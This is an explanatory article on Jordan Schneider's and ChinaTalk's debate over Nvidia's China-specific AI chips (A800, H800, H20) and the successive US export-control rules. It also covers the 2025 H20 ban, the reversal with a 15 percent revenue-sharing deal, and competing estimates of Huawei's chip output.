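# Jordan Schneider on Nvidia's chips for China and US export controls

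## Schneider, ChinaTalk and the first chips built for China

Jordan Schneider is the founder and editor-in-chief of ChinaTalk, a podcast, newsletter and small research group on China and technology. In a 2026 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, he said he studied history at Yale and worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater, then moved to Beijing in 2017 to study at Peking University's Yenching Academy. He spent three years in China and started ChinaTalk there. His biography on an October 2023 *ChinaTalk* episode page also lists jobs at the consultancy Eurasia Group and the Chinese short-video company Kwai (Kuaishou). ChinaTalk now has about five researchers, but much of the technical argument on the show comes from guests. When the US government restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, Schneider convened four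 analysts to discuss, among other things, how China might get round the rules, according to Lawfare, the national-security site that carries the podcast.

Most of these chips come from Nvidia, the US company that leads the market for AI processors. After the 2022 restrictions, and again after those of 2023, Nvidia designed versions of its chips with some features cut to fall just below the limits. Schneider's dispute with Nvidia and the US government is over whether Nvidia should be free to sell these China-specific chips, and how officials could write limits that a chip designer cannot engineer around.

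The limits were set by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) states that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, and to watch its own citizens. The rule required a licence for any chip above a set performance threshold rather than banning sales outright, but BIS would presume against granting most licences. The rule also covered certain chips made abroad with US technology, which matters because Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, is in Taiwan. Parallel restrictions covered the machines, parts and servicing that factories need to make chips.

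Developers use AI chips for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting billions of numerical weights over weeks of calculation, usually on thousands of chips at once. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Schneider cares about the supply of chips because he expects computing power to decide how much China and the United States each gain from AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he argued that the two countries would end up roughly level in data and algorithms, partly because each can copy the other. He estimated that the rest of the world had ten or twelve times as much computing power as China.

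### The October 2022 test

BIS defined the 2022 threshold with two measurements, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached the limit on both.

One was computing speed. BIS multiplied the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers involved, which is how many binary digits the chip uses to store each one. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, so the multiplication puts different kinds of arithmetic on a single scale. The limit was 4,800. In the rule's example, a chip reaches it with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip has several scores, the highest counts.

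The other was interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The limit was a total of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) across all the chip's connections. BIS excluded traffic to and from "volatile memories", the working memory beside the processor.

Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training, reached both limits. Its datasheet lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and 312 × 16 is 4,992. The chip's NVLink connection to neighbouring chips runs at 600 GB/s. The newer and much faster H100 exceeded both limits.

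The test restricted only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia needed to lower only one number, and it chose the interconnect speed.

### The A800 and H800

The A800 is an A100 with a slower NVLink. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a guide for buyers of Lenovo's servers, describes the link as the only difference between the two chips, with 400 GB/s instead of 600. The chip's other external connection adds 64 GB/s, for a total of 464, well under the limit. The A800 kept the A100's 312 trillion operations per second, and so the same computing score of 4,992. The server version also kept the A100's memory bandwidth of 2,039 GB/s, the speed at which the chip reads from and writes to its own memory.

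The H800 did the same for the H100, with a deeper cut. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by engineers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who used the H800, says its NVLink speed fell from 900 GB/s to 400. Its computing score stayed far above the limit of 4,800. Lenovo Press lists 1,513 trillion 16-bit operations per second for one version of the H800, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut for skipping zeros that BIS does not count. Halving the figure to remove sparsity and multiplying by 16, for the number of bits, gives about 12,100, two and a half times the limit. Nvidia also cut the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations use and AI training mostly does not. The DeepSeek paper attributes both cuts to regulation, but the 64-bit cut made no difference to the chip test because only a chip's highest score counts.

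Nvidia was open about this. A spokesperson told Reuters in November 2022 that the A800 met the government's "clear test", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*. That defence is fair as far as it goes, because BIS had published a numerical limit and the A800 complied with it.

DeepSeek's work is the best evidence on whether the slower link mattered in practice. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training the company's V3 model on 2,048 H800s. A model of that size does not fit on one chip, so engineers must divide the work, and some ways of dividing it need far more traffic between chips than others. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer and must constantly swap partial results. DeepSeek avoided it during training because the H800's link was too slow. It relied instead on pipeline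 parallelism, in which different chips hold different layers and pass results down the line, and it scheduled the work so that chips computed while data was in transit. It also fitted each eight-chip server with eight fast network cards to make up for some of the lost bandwidth. DeepSeek's engineers called the reduction "significant", and working around it took extra effort, but they still trained the model. One training run cannot show how much faster the same team would have gone with H100s.

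TechNode (2023), citing the Financial Times, reported in August that the Chinese companies Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year for $1 billion, or roughly $10,000 each, along with $4 billion of processors for 2024. Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Wafer Wars*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that Nvidia had shipped "hundreds of thousands" of A800s and H800s to China by October. They judged the two chips nearly identical to the originals in actual AI work.

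### Schneider's first proposals

In the summer of 2023 Schneider co-wrote an article for Foreign Policy on Chinese companies that obtained chips the rule did cover. His co-authors were Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI. CNAS's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023) dates the article to 21 June. Schneider republished the text on ChinaTalk three weeks later as *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023).

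The article described two routes: smuggling, and remote access, which means using chips in another country's data centre over the internet. The authors cited reports that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China, and that the blacklisted company iFlyTek was legally renting Nvidia chips through the cloud. They proposed random inspections to counter smuggling. Sellers would register every controlled chip with BIS under a unique number and report any resale or loss, and inspectors would visit a random sample of owners to confirm they still had their chips. The authors estimated that 5,000 checks a year, costing less than $5 million, would give BIS more than 90 percent confidence that nobody was smuggling chips on the scale of a supercomputer.

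A short calculation shows why so few checks could be enough. If a share *f* of all registered chips has gone missing, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 5,000 checks, that chance reaches 90 percent once *f* is about 0.046 percent, or about 460 chips in every million, while a large AI cluster needs thousands. The calculation assumes that owners cannot fool the inspectors and that every chip is registered, and smugglers would try to make both assumptions false.

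The three authors opposed a blanket ban on remote access. They argued that Chinese customers would rent from providers outside the United States instead, while an American provider can at least see who its customers are and cut them off. They wanted cloud companies to run identity checks modelled on banking rules, with the strictest checks for anyone renting thousands of controlled chips at once. They also asked Congress for a larger BIS budget, noting that the bureau had only two export-enforcement staff in China.

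Schneider and colleagues took the threshold as given and did not discuss the A800 or H800. Yet if SemiAnalysis's count is right, Nvidia's legal sales of those chips were several times larger than the reported smuggling. By September 2023, after the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with an unexpectedly advanced processor, Schneider had widened his complaint. The notice for a *ChinaTalk* episode that month called the whole export control regime "porous" and promised a discussion of how to tighten it.

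### The October 2023 update

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the threshold on 17 October 2023. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), explained that chips below the old limits could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. BIS dropped the interconnect test, so slowing a chip's interconnect no longer helped it avoid the controls. It kept the limit of 4,800 on computing speed but renamed the measure total processing performance. It also defined what counts as an operation, because exporters had complained that the 2022 text could be read in several ways.

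They also added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, Nvidia could have sold smaller chips that each scored under 4,800 and left customers to combine them. Half an A100, for example, would score only 2,496, and two halves would do the work of the whole chip. But each half would also have half the area, so its density would still be 6.04, the same as the A100's. Under the new rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence if it scores 4,800 or more, or if it scores 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92, a threshold BIS set just below the A100's density.

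Below that level, BIS created a notification tier for data-centre chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density between 3.2 and 5.92. A company must notify BIS before exporting one of these chips to China, and the government then has 25 days to decide whether the sale needs a licence. Gaming chips are exempt from the rule unless they score 4,800 or more, in which case they also require notification.

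The table applies both tests to five Nvidia chips, using scores from *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans 2023), a report by the research firm Rhodium Group.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.45 | Licence | Licence |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Free (slow interconnect) | Licence |
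| L40 | 2,896 | 4.76 | Free | Notification |
| V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 2.45 | Free | Free |

The H800, at about 12,100, also needed a licence, as did some chips that Nvidia had not built for China. Fortune (2023) reported from Nvidia's filing of 24 October that the government had told the company the rules applied at once, without the planned 30-day delay, and covered the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. Chinese orders worth more than $5 billion for 2024 were in doubt. Patel and colleagues wrote that the rules also covered Intel's Gaudi 2 and AMD's MI250X and MI300. They were surprised that the rules covered Nvidia's small L4, which was well below the level that even advocates of strict controls wanted to restrict.

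BIS closed another gap by requiring a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, which had been able to buy through foreign subsidiaries. It asked for public comments on remote access but did not restrict it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from American cloud providers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that broad controls imposed by one country would push foreign customers towards other suppliers without making the United States safer, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023). Companies that commented on the 2022 rule had argued that revenue from China pays for the research that keeps American firms ahead, and that restrictions give Chinese suppliers a protected market. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted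 that Chinese firms might try to replace American ones, but replied that it had aimed the controls at items China could not yet make for itself. That answer holds only while China cannot make them, so the strength of the industry's case depends on how quickly Chinese chipmakers improve. Nvidia itself told investors that demand elsewhere was strong enough to prevent any meaningful short-term loss, Hetzner reported in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (2023).

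### The reaction on ChinaTalk

Schneider recorded an episode almost immediately with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, Doug O'Laughlin of the semiconductor newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, and Jon, who runs the channel Asianometry. The transcript, *New Export Controls!* (2023), appeared on ChinaTalk under the byline Pagoda Capital News. Schneider opened by warning that recording so soon was "irresponsible" and that their views were half-baked.

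Patel said the flaw in the 2022 rule was that a company could turn down one feature of a chip, leave everything else excellent and ship it. The A800's specifications show much the same thing. Patel thought the new rule was "near perfect" at closing that gap, while O'Laughlin called it smart but "pretty draconian". Schneider asked whether the exemption for gaming chips left a large loophole, and Patel doubted it. Patel said smugglers would get some chips into China, but not billions of dollars' worth every quarter.

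Schneider welcomed the rule but thought BIS should have seen the problem ten months earlier. He found it strange that officials had not told Nvidia to spare its engineers the work of designing chips for China. He said Nvidia had "tiptoed right up to the line" and that the notification tier now gave it one more requirement to meet. Goujon and Kleinhans thought the new rule delivered the warning Schneider had wanted, telling chip designers "don't even bother" because the rules would eventually cover any new product. But during the delay Nvidia had already sold chips that no later rule could reach.

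Schneider also named two gaps BIS had left. Foreign companies could keep servicing chipmaking tools already in China, and Chinese companies could keep renting computing power. Tencent could train a model on Amazon's cloud, and he thought even the Chinese army could, though neither could buy the chips and run them itself.

The guests were much less impressed by the new limits on chipmaking tools. Patel and O'Laughlin complained about the 1980i, a machine from the Dutch company ASML that prints circuit patterns onto silicon. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, had imported it freely and used it to make chips a generation or two beyond what the 2022 rule was meant to allow. O'Laughlin said 46 percent of ASML's sales in the latest quarter had gone to China. Jon had no sympathy for ASML over the lost revenue and suggested that it improve its newer machines instead. Schneider proposed judging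 the policy by whether exports of chipmaking tools to China fell over the following quarters.

### The missing limit on memory

Schneider asked whether Nvidia, AMD or Intel had any technical way round the new rule. O'Laughlin guessed that they would "figure out something clever" but that any such chip would be mediocre, because "the memory bandwidth restriction is really the killer". The rule contained no such restriction. BIS counted operations per second and the area of the processor, and officials later confirmed that separate memory stacks do not count towards the area, according to CSET. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory placed beside the processor in advanced AI chips, was among the warning signs that should make a chip factory examine a customer's design more closely, but it did not affect whether Nvidia needed a licence.

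Patel and colleagues made a similar forecast a few days after the episode. They said Nvidia could not build another China-specific chip because the density limit would force the company back to something like its V100 of 2017. They were close on computing speed. The H100's figures imply an area of about 814 square millimetres, and a chip of that size must score below 2,400 to avoid both the licence requirement and the notification tier. That is about 15 percent of the H100's score and not far above the V100's 2,000. But the rule did not require Nvidia to pair such a slow processor with slow memory.

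Memory can matter more than the processor for inference. To produce each new word or fragment of a word, a chip has to read the model's weights out of memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Patel had told Schneider on the show that it was a mistake to think weaker chips would be good enough for inference, and that serving a popular model takes more chips than training it. Nvidia built the H20 with modest computing speed and very fast memory, which made it poor at training but good at inference. The US placed new controls on high-bandwidth memory itself only in December 2024, as Lawfare noted when it announced that month's ChinaTalk episode.

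## The H20 and the ban of April 2025

SemiAnalysis withdrew its forecast within weeks. On 9 November 2023, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that, "to our surprise", Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China and would start mass production within a month. The most important was the H20, which SemiAnalysis said would run language models more than 20 percent faster than the H100.

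### Fitting under the thresholds

The H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second, according to TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025). That figure is for 8-bit numbers, so the chip's total processing performance is 296 × 8, or 2,368. If it had reached 2,400, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before exporting the chip.

The H20 also passed the density test. The Council on Foreign Relations describes it as a degraded H200, a Nvidia chip released after the H100. The H200 contains the same processor as the H100, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Assuming the H20 has the same area as the H100, its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip with its score would have required notification. Nvidia could therefore sell the H20 in China without a licence or notification.

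The memory figures in the table come from Somala, in *Ban the H20*, a guest post on ChinaTalk.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.45 | about 2.9 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |

The H20 has about one seventh of the H100's computing speed, but more and faster memory. Lennart Heim, by then at the research organisation RAND, explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* in August 2025 that Nvidia gave the H20 six stacks of high-bandwidth memory instead of five. He called this a "neat trick" because BIS did not control memory bandwidth.

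### Why fast memory helps inference

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It can process all the tokens of a question in parallel because it has them from the start, but it has to write the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to reread the model's weights and the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so that the chip doesn't have to calculate them again.

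A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 GB. Reading all the weights once takes the H100 about 20.6 milliseconds and the H20 about 17.5. The arithmetic for one token, at roughly two operations per weight, takes the H100 0.07 milliseconds and the H20 0.47. Both chips spend nearly all their time reading memory, so the H20's slower processor hardly matters, and the H20 produces tokens about 18 percent faster than the H100. Somala puts the H20's advantage in peak speed at a similar 20 percent.

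The advantage shrinks when a chip answers many requests at once, because the chip reads the weights once for the whole batch but does separate arithmetic for each request. In the same example, arithmetic becomes the H20's bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous requests, compared with about 290 for the H100. But each request needs its own cache, which grows with the length of the text. After loading the 70 GB model, the H100 has 10 GB left for caches and the H20 has 26 GB. With long texts, the caches fill the memory before the batch gets large, and reading them takes up much of the time.

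Somala estimates that chips use only about 10 percent of their computing capacity when generating tokens, compared with 30 to 50 percent in training. He adds that DeepSeek found a way to shrink the cache by more than 90 percent, which makes computing speed the main limit again for short and medium-length texts. He argues that memory remains the limit for long texts.

Nvidia designed the H20 before reasoning models became common. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better when they write more. This requires more tokens for each question and longer caches, which suits the H20. Developers also began to use inference for training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many attempts at a problem and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the successful ones. The H20 was poor at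 conventional training, but it could now help build new models. Heim said the H20's importance "only went up" as a result.

### The March 2025 case for a ban

On 7 March 2025, ChinaTalk published *Ban the H20* by Venkat Somala, who had worked for the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He argued that US controls concentrated on training and left a gap for inference just as inference was becoming a source of progress in AI. His examples were reasoning models, AI agents, which call on a model repeatedly during a task, and automated research, where more inference lets more AI researchers work in parallel. He cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia had made over one million H20s in 2024, most of which probably went to China.

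Somala wanted the government to act quickly because export controls usually take one to two years to have their full effect. Companies keep using the chips they already own, and Chinese companies had stockpiled H800s before the October 2023 rule stopped their sale. He expected a longer delay for inference chips, since a chip one generation old may still deliver 60 to 70 percent of a current chip's inference performance. Every month of more sales would add to a stock that China could use for years.

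Somala's argument about efficiency is weaker. He calculated that if China had one fifteenth of America's hardware but ran its models 30 times as efficiently, it could do twice as much inference. He was thinking of DeepSeek's R1, which he said cost about 27 times less to run than o1. But DeepSeek published its methods, and a reader pointed out under the post that Western companies could readily adopt them.

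Another reader, commenting on ChinaTalk, suggested that BIS had deliberately left inference chips unrestricted. Even the bureau's December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory exempted memory already attached to a processor. The reader expected inference to make up at least 90 percent of future demand for AI computing. If Nvidia left that market, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would collect the revenue and could spend it on developing training chips. Selling the H20 would deny them that revenue while the United States still withheld the best training hardware. The reader thought this reasoning failed once developers shifted computing towards reinforcement learning, where inference chips are useful.

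The comment was a guess about BIS's motives, and Heim gave a different account. He said many Biden officials had wanted to act against the H20 but disagreed among themselves and ran out of time. Huawei also could not have replaced Nvidia quickly. According to Somala's figures, it planned to make 400,000 AI chips in 2025, fewer than half the number of H20s that Nvidia had made the year before.

### From reprieve to ban

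Chinese companies expected a ban and stocked up. They bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to The Information, as cited in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025). Nvidia had yet to deliver much of this.

On 4 April Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's Florida club. Five days later Feng and Allyn reported for NPR that the White House had paused its planned export controls on the H20. One of their sources said the pause came after Nvidia promised to invest in American data centres. They could not establish whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the dinner.

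The government told Nvidia the opposite that same day. NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2025), a stock-market filing of 15 April, states that officials told the company on 9 April that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. On 14 April they added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

Heim said the government had used an is-informed letter, which lets BIS tell a company that a product now needs a licence without issuing a new rule. According to Nvidia's filing, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip matching its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. BIS had left both measures out of its 2023 thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also applied to AMD's MI308. Because the letter required a licence and did not ban sales outright, Trump could allow sales again that summer in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

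The government's stated reason was that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer, which US rules already prohibited above a certain size. The Institute for Progress had made the same argument in a report published shortly before Nvidia's disclosure. It estimated the pending orders at 1.3 million chips. To stay within the limit, buyers would have had to split them among about 500 data centres, each with fewer than 2,700 chips, which made little sense because AI companies gain so much from large clusters. The institute also thought Tencent had probably broken the limit already, because training its Hunyuan-Large model on a cluster within the limit would have taken at least four months. It inferred this from the model's size, and Tencent had not disclosed the training time. The institute wanted BIS to follow the letter with a permanent rule, for example by making memory bandwidth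 part of the threshold.

Nvidia first warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In its results that May, NVIDIA (2025) put the charge at $4.5 billion, for unsold H20s and purchases it had committed to. It had sold $4.6 billion of the chips that quarter before the ban and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Its total revenue still rose 69 percent from a year earlier.

### Schneider's reaction

In early March, Schneider predicted on CNBC that the Trump administration would take a hard line on chip exports, according to CNAS's *Expect Trump Administration to Come Down Hard on Chip Exports* (2025). By mid-April he thought Trump had given in. On 15 April he complained on TBPN (2025), a daily technology talk show, that the United States was selling chips to China because Huang had paid a million dollars for "a burnt steak at Mar-a-Lago". He also blamed Biden for never restricting the H20. He was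 wrong about Trump's decision, but Nvidia disclosed the ban only that day.

Schneider saw "no upside" in selling chips directly to China. He said Nvidia would be fine without the revenue, which he put at about $2 billion. John Coogan, one of the hosts, replied that $2 billion of chips was too little to matter when each of the largest American companies was spending $65 billion a year. Schneider answered that it might still be enough for a Chinese company to follow close behind the American leaders. The $2 billion figure was much too low, since Nvidia's completed and blocked H20 sales came to $7.1 billion in that quarter alone. The loss was therefore larger than Schneider suggested, though Nvidia could absorb it, and Coogan's objection is much weaker.

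Schneider preferred that Nvidia sell the chips to data centres in Malaysia, where Chinese companies could rent them, because the United States could cut off access later. He had taken a similar position on remote access in his 2023 article with Fist and Heim.

Aaron Ginn, who runs a data-centre software company, defended the H20 sales later in the same broadcast. He said he could sympathise with export controls if China were five years behind, but he put the gap in chips at less than a year. He thought the United States should spread its technology as widely as possible. Otherwise, he argued, Huawei would offer other countries a cheaper chip that was 80 percent as good, without the threat of cutting them off. Ginn's case depends heavily on his estimate of the gap. The Institute for Progress reported that Huawei's best chip had about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance, and that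 Huawei could not make it in large numbers without foreign components.

### The gaps in the ban

Schneider discussed the ban on 18 April with Bill Reinsch of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Jay Goldberg, who writes the semiconductor blog Digits to Dollars. In the transcript, ChinaTalk's *Trump's Semis Trade Policy*, Schneider said the ban had taken too long and left Huawei two ways to keep improving. Huawei could still get chips from TSMC, and Chinese factories could still buy chipmaking tools. He called the result a "worst-case scenario" because the US government had removed Huawei's main foreign competitor without cutting off Huawei's supplies.

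The Institute for Progress reported that Huawei had used shell companies to buy more than two million processors from TSMC, in violation of US controls. A new rule in early 2025 required chip manufacturers to check their customers more carefully, but Goldberg expected Huawei to keep finding new ways to obtain chips.

Dylan Patel made a similar complaint about chipmaking tools in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, which appeared the same week. He accepted that the H20 ban might have been necessary but said the government should have restricted the tools first. He argued that SMIC could make millions of AI processors for Huawei even if only 20 percent of the chips from its factories worked. He also said Huawei made up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its new system delivered two to three times the performance of Nvidia's best rack but used about four times as much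 electricity. Patel thought the higher electricity use was acceptable because China builds power plants quickly.

Goldberg had doubts about the ban. China had 20 to 30 companies designing AI processors, and he thought that once they had taken Nvidia's place in the market, nobody could dislodge them. He could not see why a government that wanted to win in AI would go after the leading American company. Schneider was less sympathetic to Nvidia. Huang had flown to Beijing immediately after the ban and met the founder of DeepSeek, which Schneider called a questionable tactical decision when China accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

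Goldberg proposed giving BIS and the Commerce Department a thousand inspectors to enforce the existing rules. He wanted them to start with the Malaysian companies that were suddenly building huge data centres. Renting out chips in Malaysia, as Schneider preferred, would require the same check. Reinsch supported more staff but doubted that Congress would pay for them. He said the only substantial increase for BIS in the 2025 budget was for dealing with Huawei equipment entering the United States.

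## The reversal and Schneider's case against selling

The ban lasted three months. On 14 July 2025 NVIDIA announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the US government had promised to grant the licences. Huang gave the news on Chinese state television, according to Fortune. Earlier that month the Commerce Department had dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software. Members of Congress asked Trump to reconsider the H20 decision, S&P Global reported, but he went ahead.

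The licences came in August. Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported on 10 August, in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, that the two companies would give the US government 15 percent of their China chip revenue in return. Trump confirmed the deal the next day. He said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had talked him down to 15, and he called the H20 "obsolete" because Huawei already had a similar chip. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Fortune's *We negotiated a little deal* (2025) described the arrangement as potentially unconstitutional.

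Heim pointed out on ChinaTalk that the government had granted licences without withdrawing the April licence requirement, so it could refuse the next application. To sell without a licence, Nvidia would need a chip no faster than the H20 and, according to press reports, with memory bandwidth below 1.4 TB/s, about a third of the H20's. Trump also said he might allow a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation, with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent. Heim replied that such a chip would still be two or three times as good as Huawei's best.

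Schneider recorded that episode in the week of the deal, with Heim and Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, a history of the semiconductor industry. They went through the main arguments for selling.

### Holding back Huawei

Supporters of the sales argued that every H20 bought in China was a sale lost to Huawei. They also argued that Chinese developers would keep writing for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, which would make a later switch to Huawei expensive. Miller recalled that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had talked about getting China addicted to American AI technology.

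The policy writer Anton Leicht gives a more careful version in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*. He argues that US controls had targeted China's ability to build the most advanced models and left its wider economy alone. The H20 mainly runs existing models, and China plans to use AI in every part of its economy. Beijing would therefore see a ban as a sign that Washington had started to target Chinese growth. Leicht thinks China might respond with sabotage of American AI projects, tighter limits on rare materials or an earlier move against Taiwan, and that a government that believes it is winning has good reason not to provoke any of these. He adds that Chinese companies using Nvidia's chips would be slower to develop models, software and chips that work closely together.

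Leicht is unsure whether this justifies the sales. He worries most that each H20 sold to China frees a Huawei chip for export, which would help China compete with the United States in other countries. The history of the controls only partly supports his fear of escalation. Schneider recalled in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that he had expected retaliation after the October 2022 rule, but Beijing had seemed unconcerned. His guest Chris McGuire, a former State Department and National Security Council official, said China began to respond in 2023 and 2024.

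In the August episode Schneider questioned the evidence that Nvidia was losing ground to Huawei. Huang often said that the controls had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 percent to 50 percent. Schneider objected that Nvidia had never published the sales figures behind this claim, and that a company's share can fall because the whole market has shrunk. Suppose Nvidia sells 95 chips and its rivals sell 5. If Nvidia's sales then drop to 5, its share falls to 50 percent even though its rivals sell no more chips than before.

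That example requires Nvidia to lose about 95 percent of its sales, and no such drop had occurred before the April ban. Nvidia earned $17 billion in China in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to *Nvidia, AMD Forced to Pay US 15% of China AI Chip Sales*. If Huang's percentages are right, rivals must have grown. Schneider's argument is stronger when he says that market share doesn't measure how many chips Huawei could supply if Nvidia left.

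Heim answered the argument about dependence more directly. He said China treats its own chip industry as an existential priority, and that making smartphone processors would advance its chip manufacturing even if nobody bought Huawei's AI chips. He thought companies would have to make the effort of switching from CUDA only once, as Google already had when it moved to its own chips. Chinese companies were buying from Huawei anyway, in case of another ban. Schneider agreed that they did not need Beijing to tell them that "this door could be closed at any time".

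Research published since then partly supports Leicht on software. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and had to go back to Nvidia, even with help from Huawei's engineers. It also expects export controls to push more work onto Ascend, which would help Huawei find and fix faults in its software, though this effect is small so far.

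McGuire made the strongest objection to the claim that selling Nvidia's chips to China would hold Huawei back. Beijing could guarantee a buyer for every chip Huawei makes and let companies buy Nvidia's H20s as well. The H20s would add to China's computing power without taking sales from Huawei. This works only while Chinese demand exceeds Huawei's supply, so the dispute depends largely on how many chips Huawei can make.

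### Huawei's output

In August 2025 Miller and Heim used the US government's figure of 200,000 Ascend chips for that year. Heim compared it with forecasts that Nvidia would sell China a million H20s, five times as many. He thought the number of chips mattered more than their quality, and if he could ask the government for one thing, it would be to sell fewer of them.

That autumn, McGuire assessed chip quantity and quality together. Using Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans, he calculated that Nvidia's chip for late 2027 would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's chip of the same year. Nvidia might make 7 to 8 million chips that year, so Huawei would need about 200 million to match it. McGuire then assumed that 30 percent of Huawei's processors would work, that 75 percent of those would survive packaging, and that half of China's advanced production would go to AI. Even with those assumptions,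 Huawei would need 11 million silicon wafers, while TSMC's entire output is 17 million a year. Schneider found this "very compelling".

McGuire's production figures were too low, however, and later estimates are much higher. He cited a Bloomberg report that Huawei would double its output to 600,000 chips in 2026, which implied about 300,000 in 2025, and said this supported the official estimate.

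| Estimate of AI chips made | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei: US officials | 200,000 | – |
| Huawei: McGuire, from Bloomberg | about 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Huawei: SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | – |
| Huawei: Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Nvidia: Epoch AI | 4.5 million | 5.9 million |

The Bloomberg report itself, carried by Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, gave a larger total for the whole Ascend range. It put 2026 production at up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold the circuits. Huawei's main chip uses two dies, so that would be enough for about 800,000 chips.

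Part of the disagreement may come from what each estimate counts. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis found that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC and was using them up in 2024 and 2025. An estimate of what Chinese factories could make alone would leave out those dies.

With 800,000 Huawei chips, Heim's ratio of five to one falls to 1.25 to one. But the H20 was valuable for its memory. A million H20s, at 4.0 TB/s each, have 4 million TB/s of memory bandwidth, while 800,000 of Huawei's best 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, would have about 2.6 million at Heim's figure of 3.2 TB/s each. A million H20s would therefore have more than doubled the memory bandwidth that Huawei added that year. The case against selling is weaker than it looked in August 2025 but still substantial for inference.

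In the 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, Schneider estimated that TSMC, Samsung and Intel would outproduce Huawei and SMIC by 10 to 13 to one for the next five years. Epoch AI estimates an even larger gap in computing power, with Huawei's 2026 chips equal to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, a ratio of 26 to one. At the low end of its uncertainty range, the ratio is still about 17 to one. By number of chips, Nvidia leads by only four to one. These figures are a rough check on Schneider's estimate because they cover one company on each side, while he was comparing whole industries.

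Memory is now Huawei's main constraint. Of the 1.5 million chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, only about 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 would be about a seventh of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

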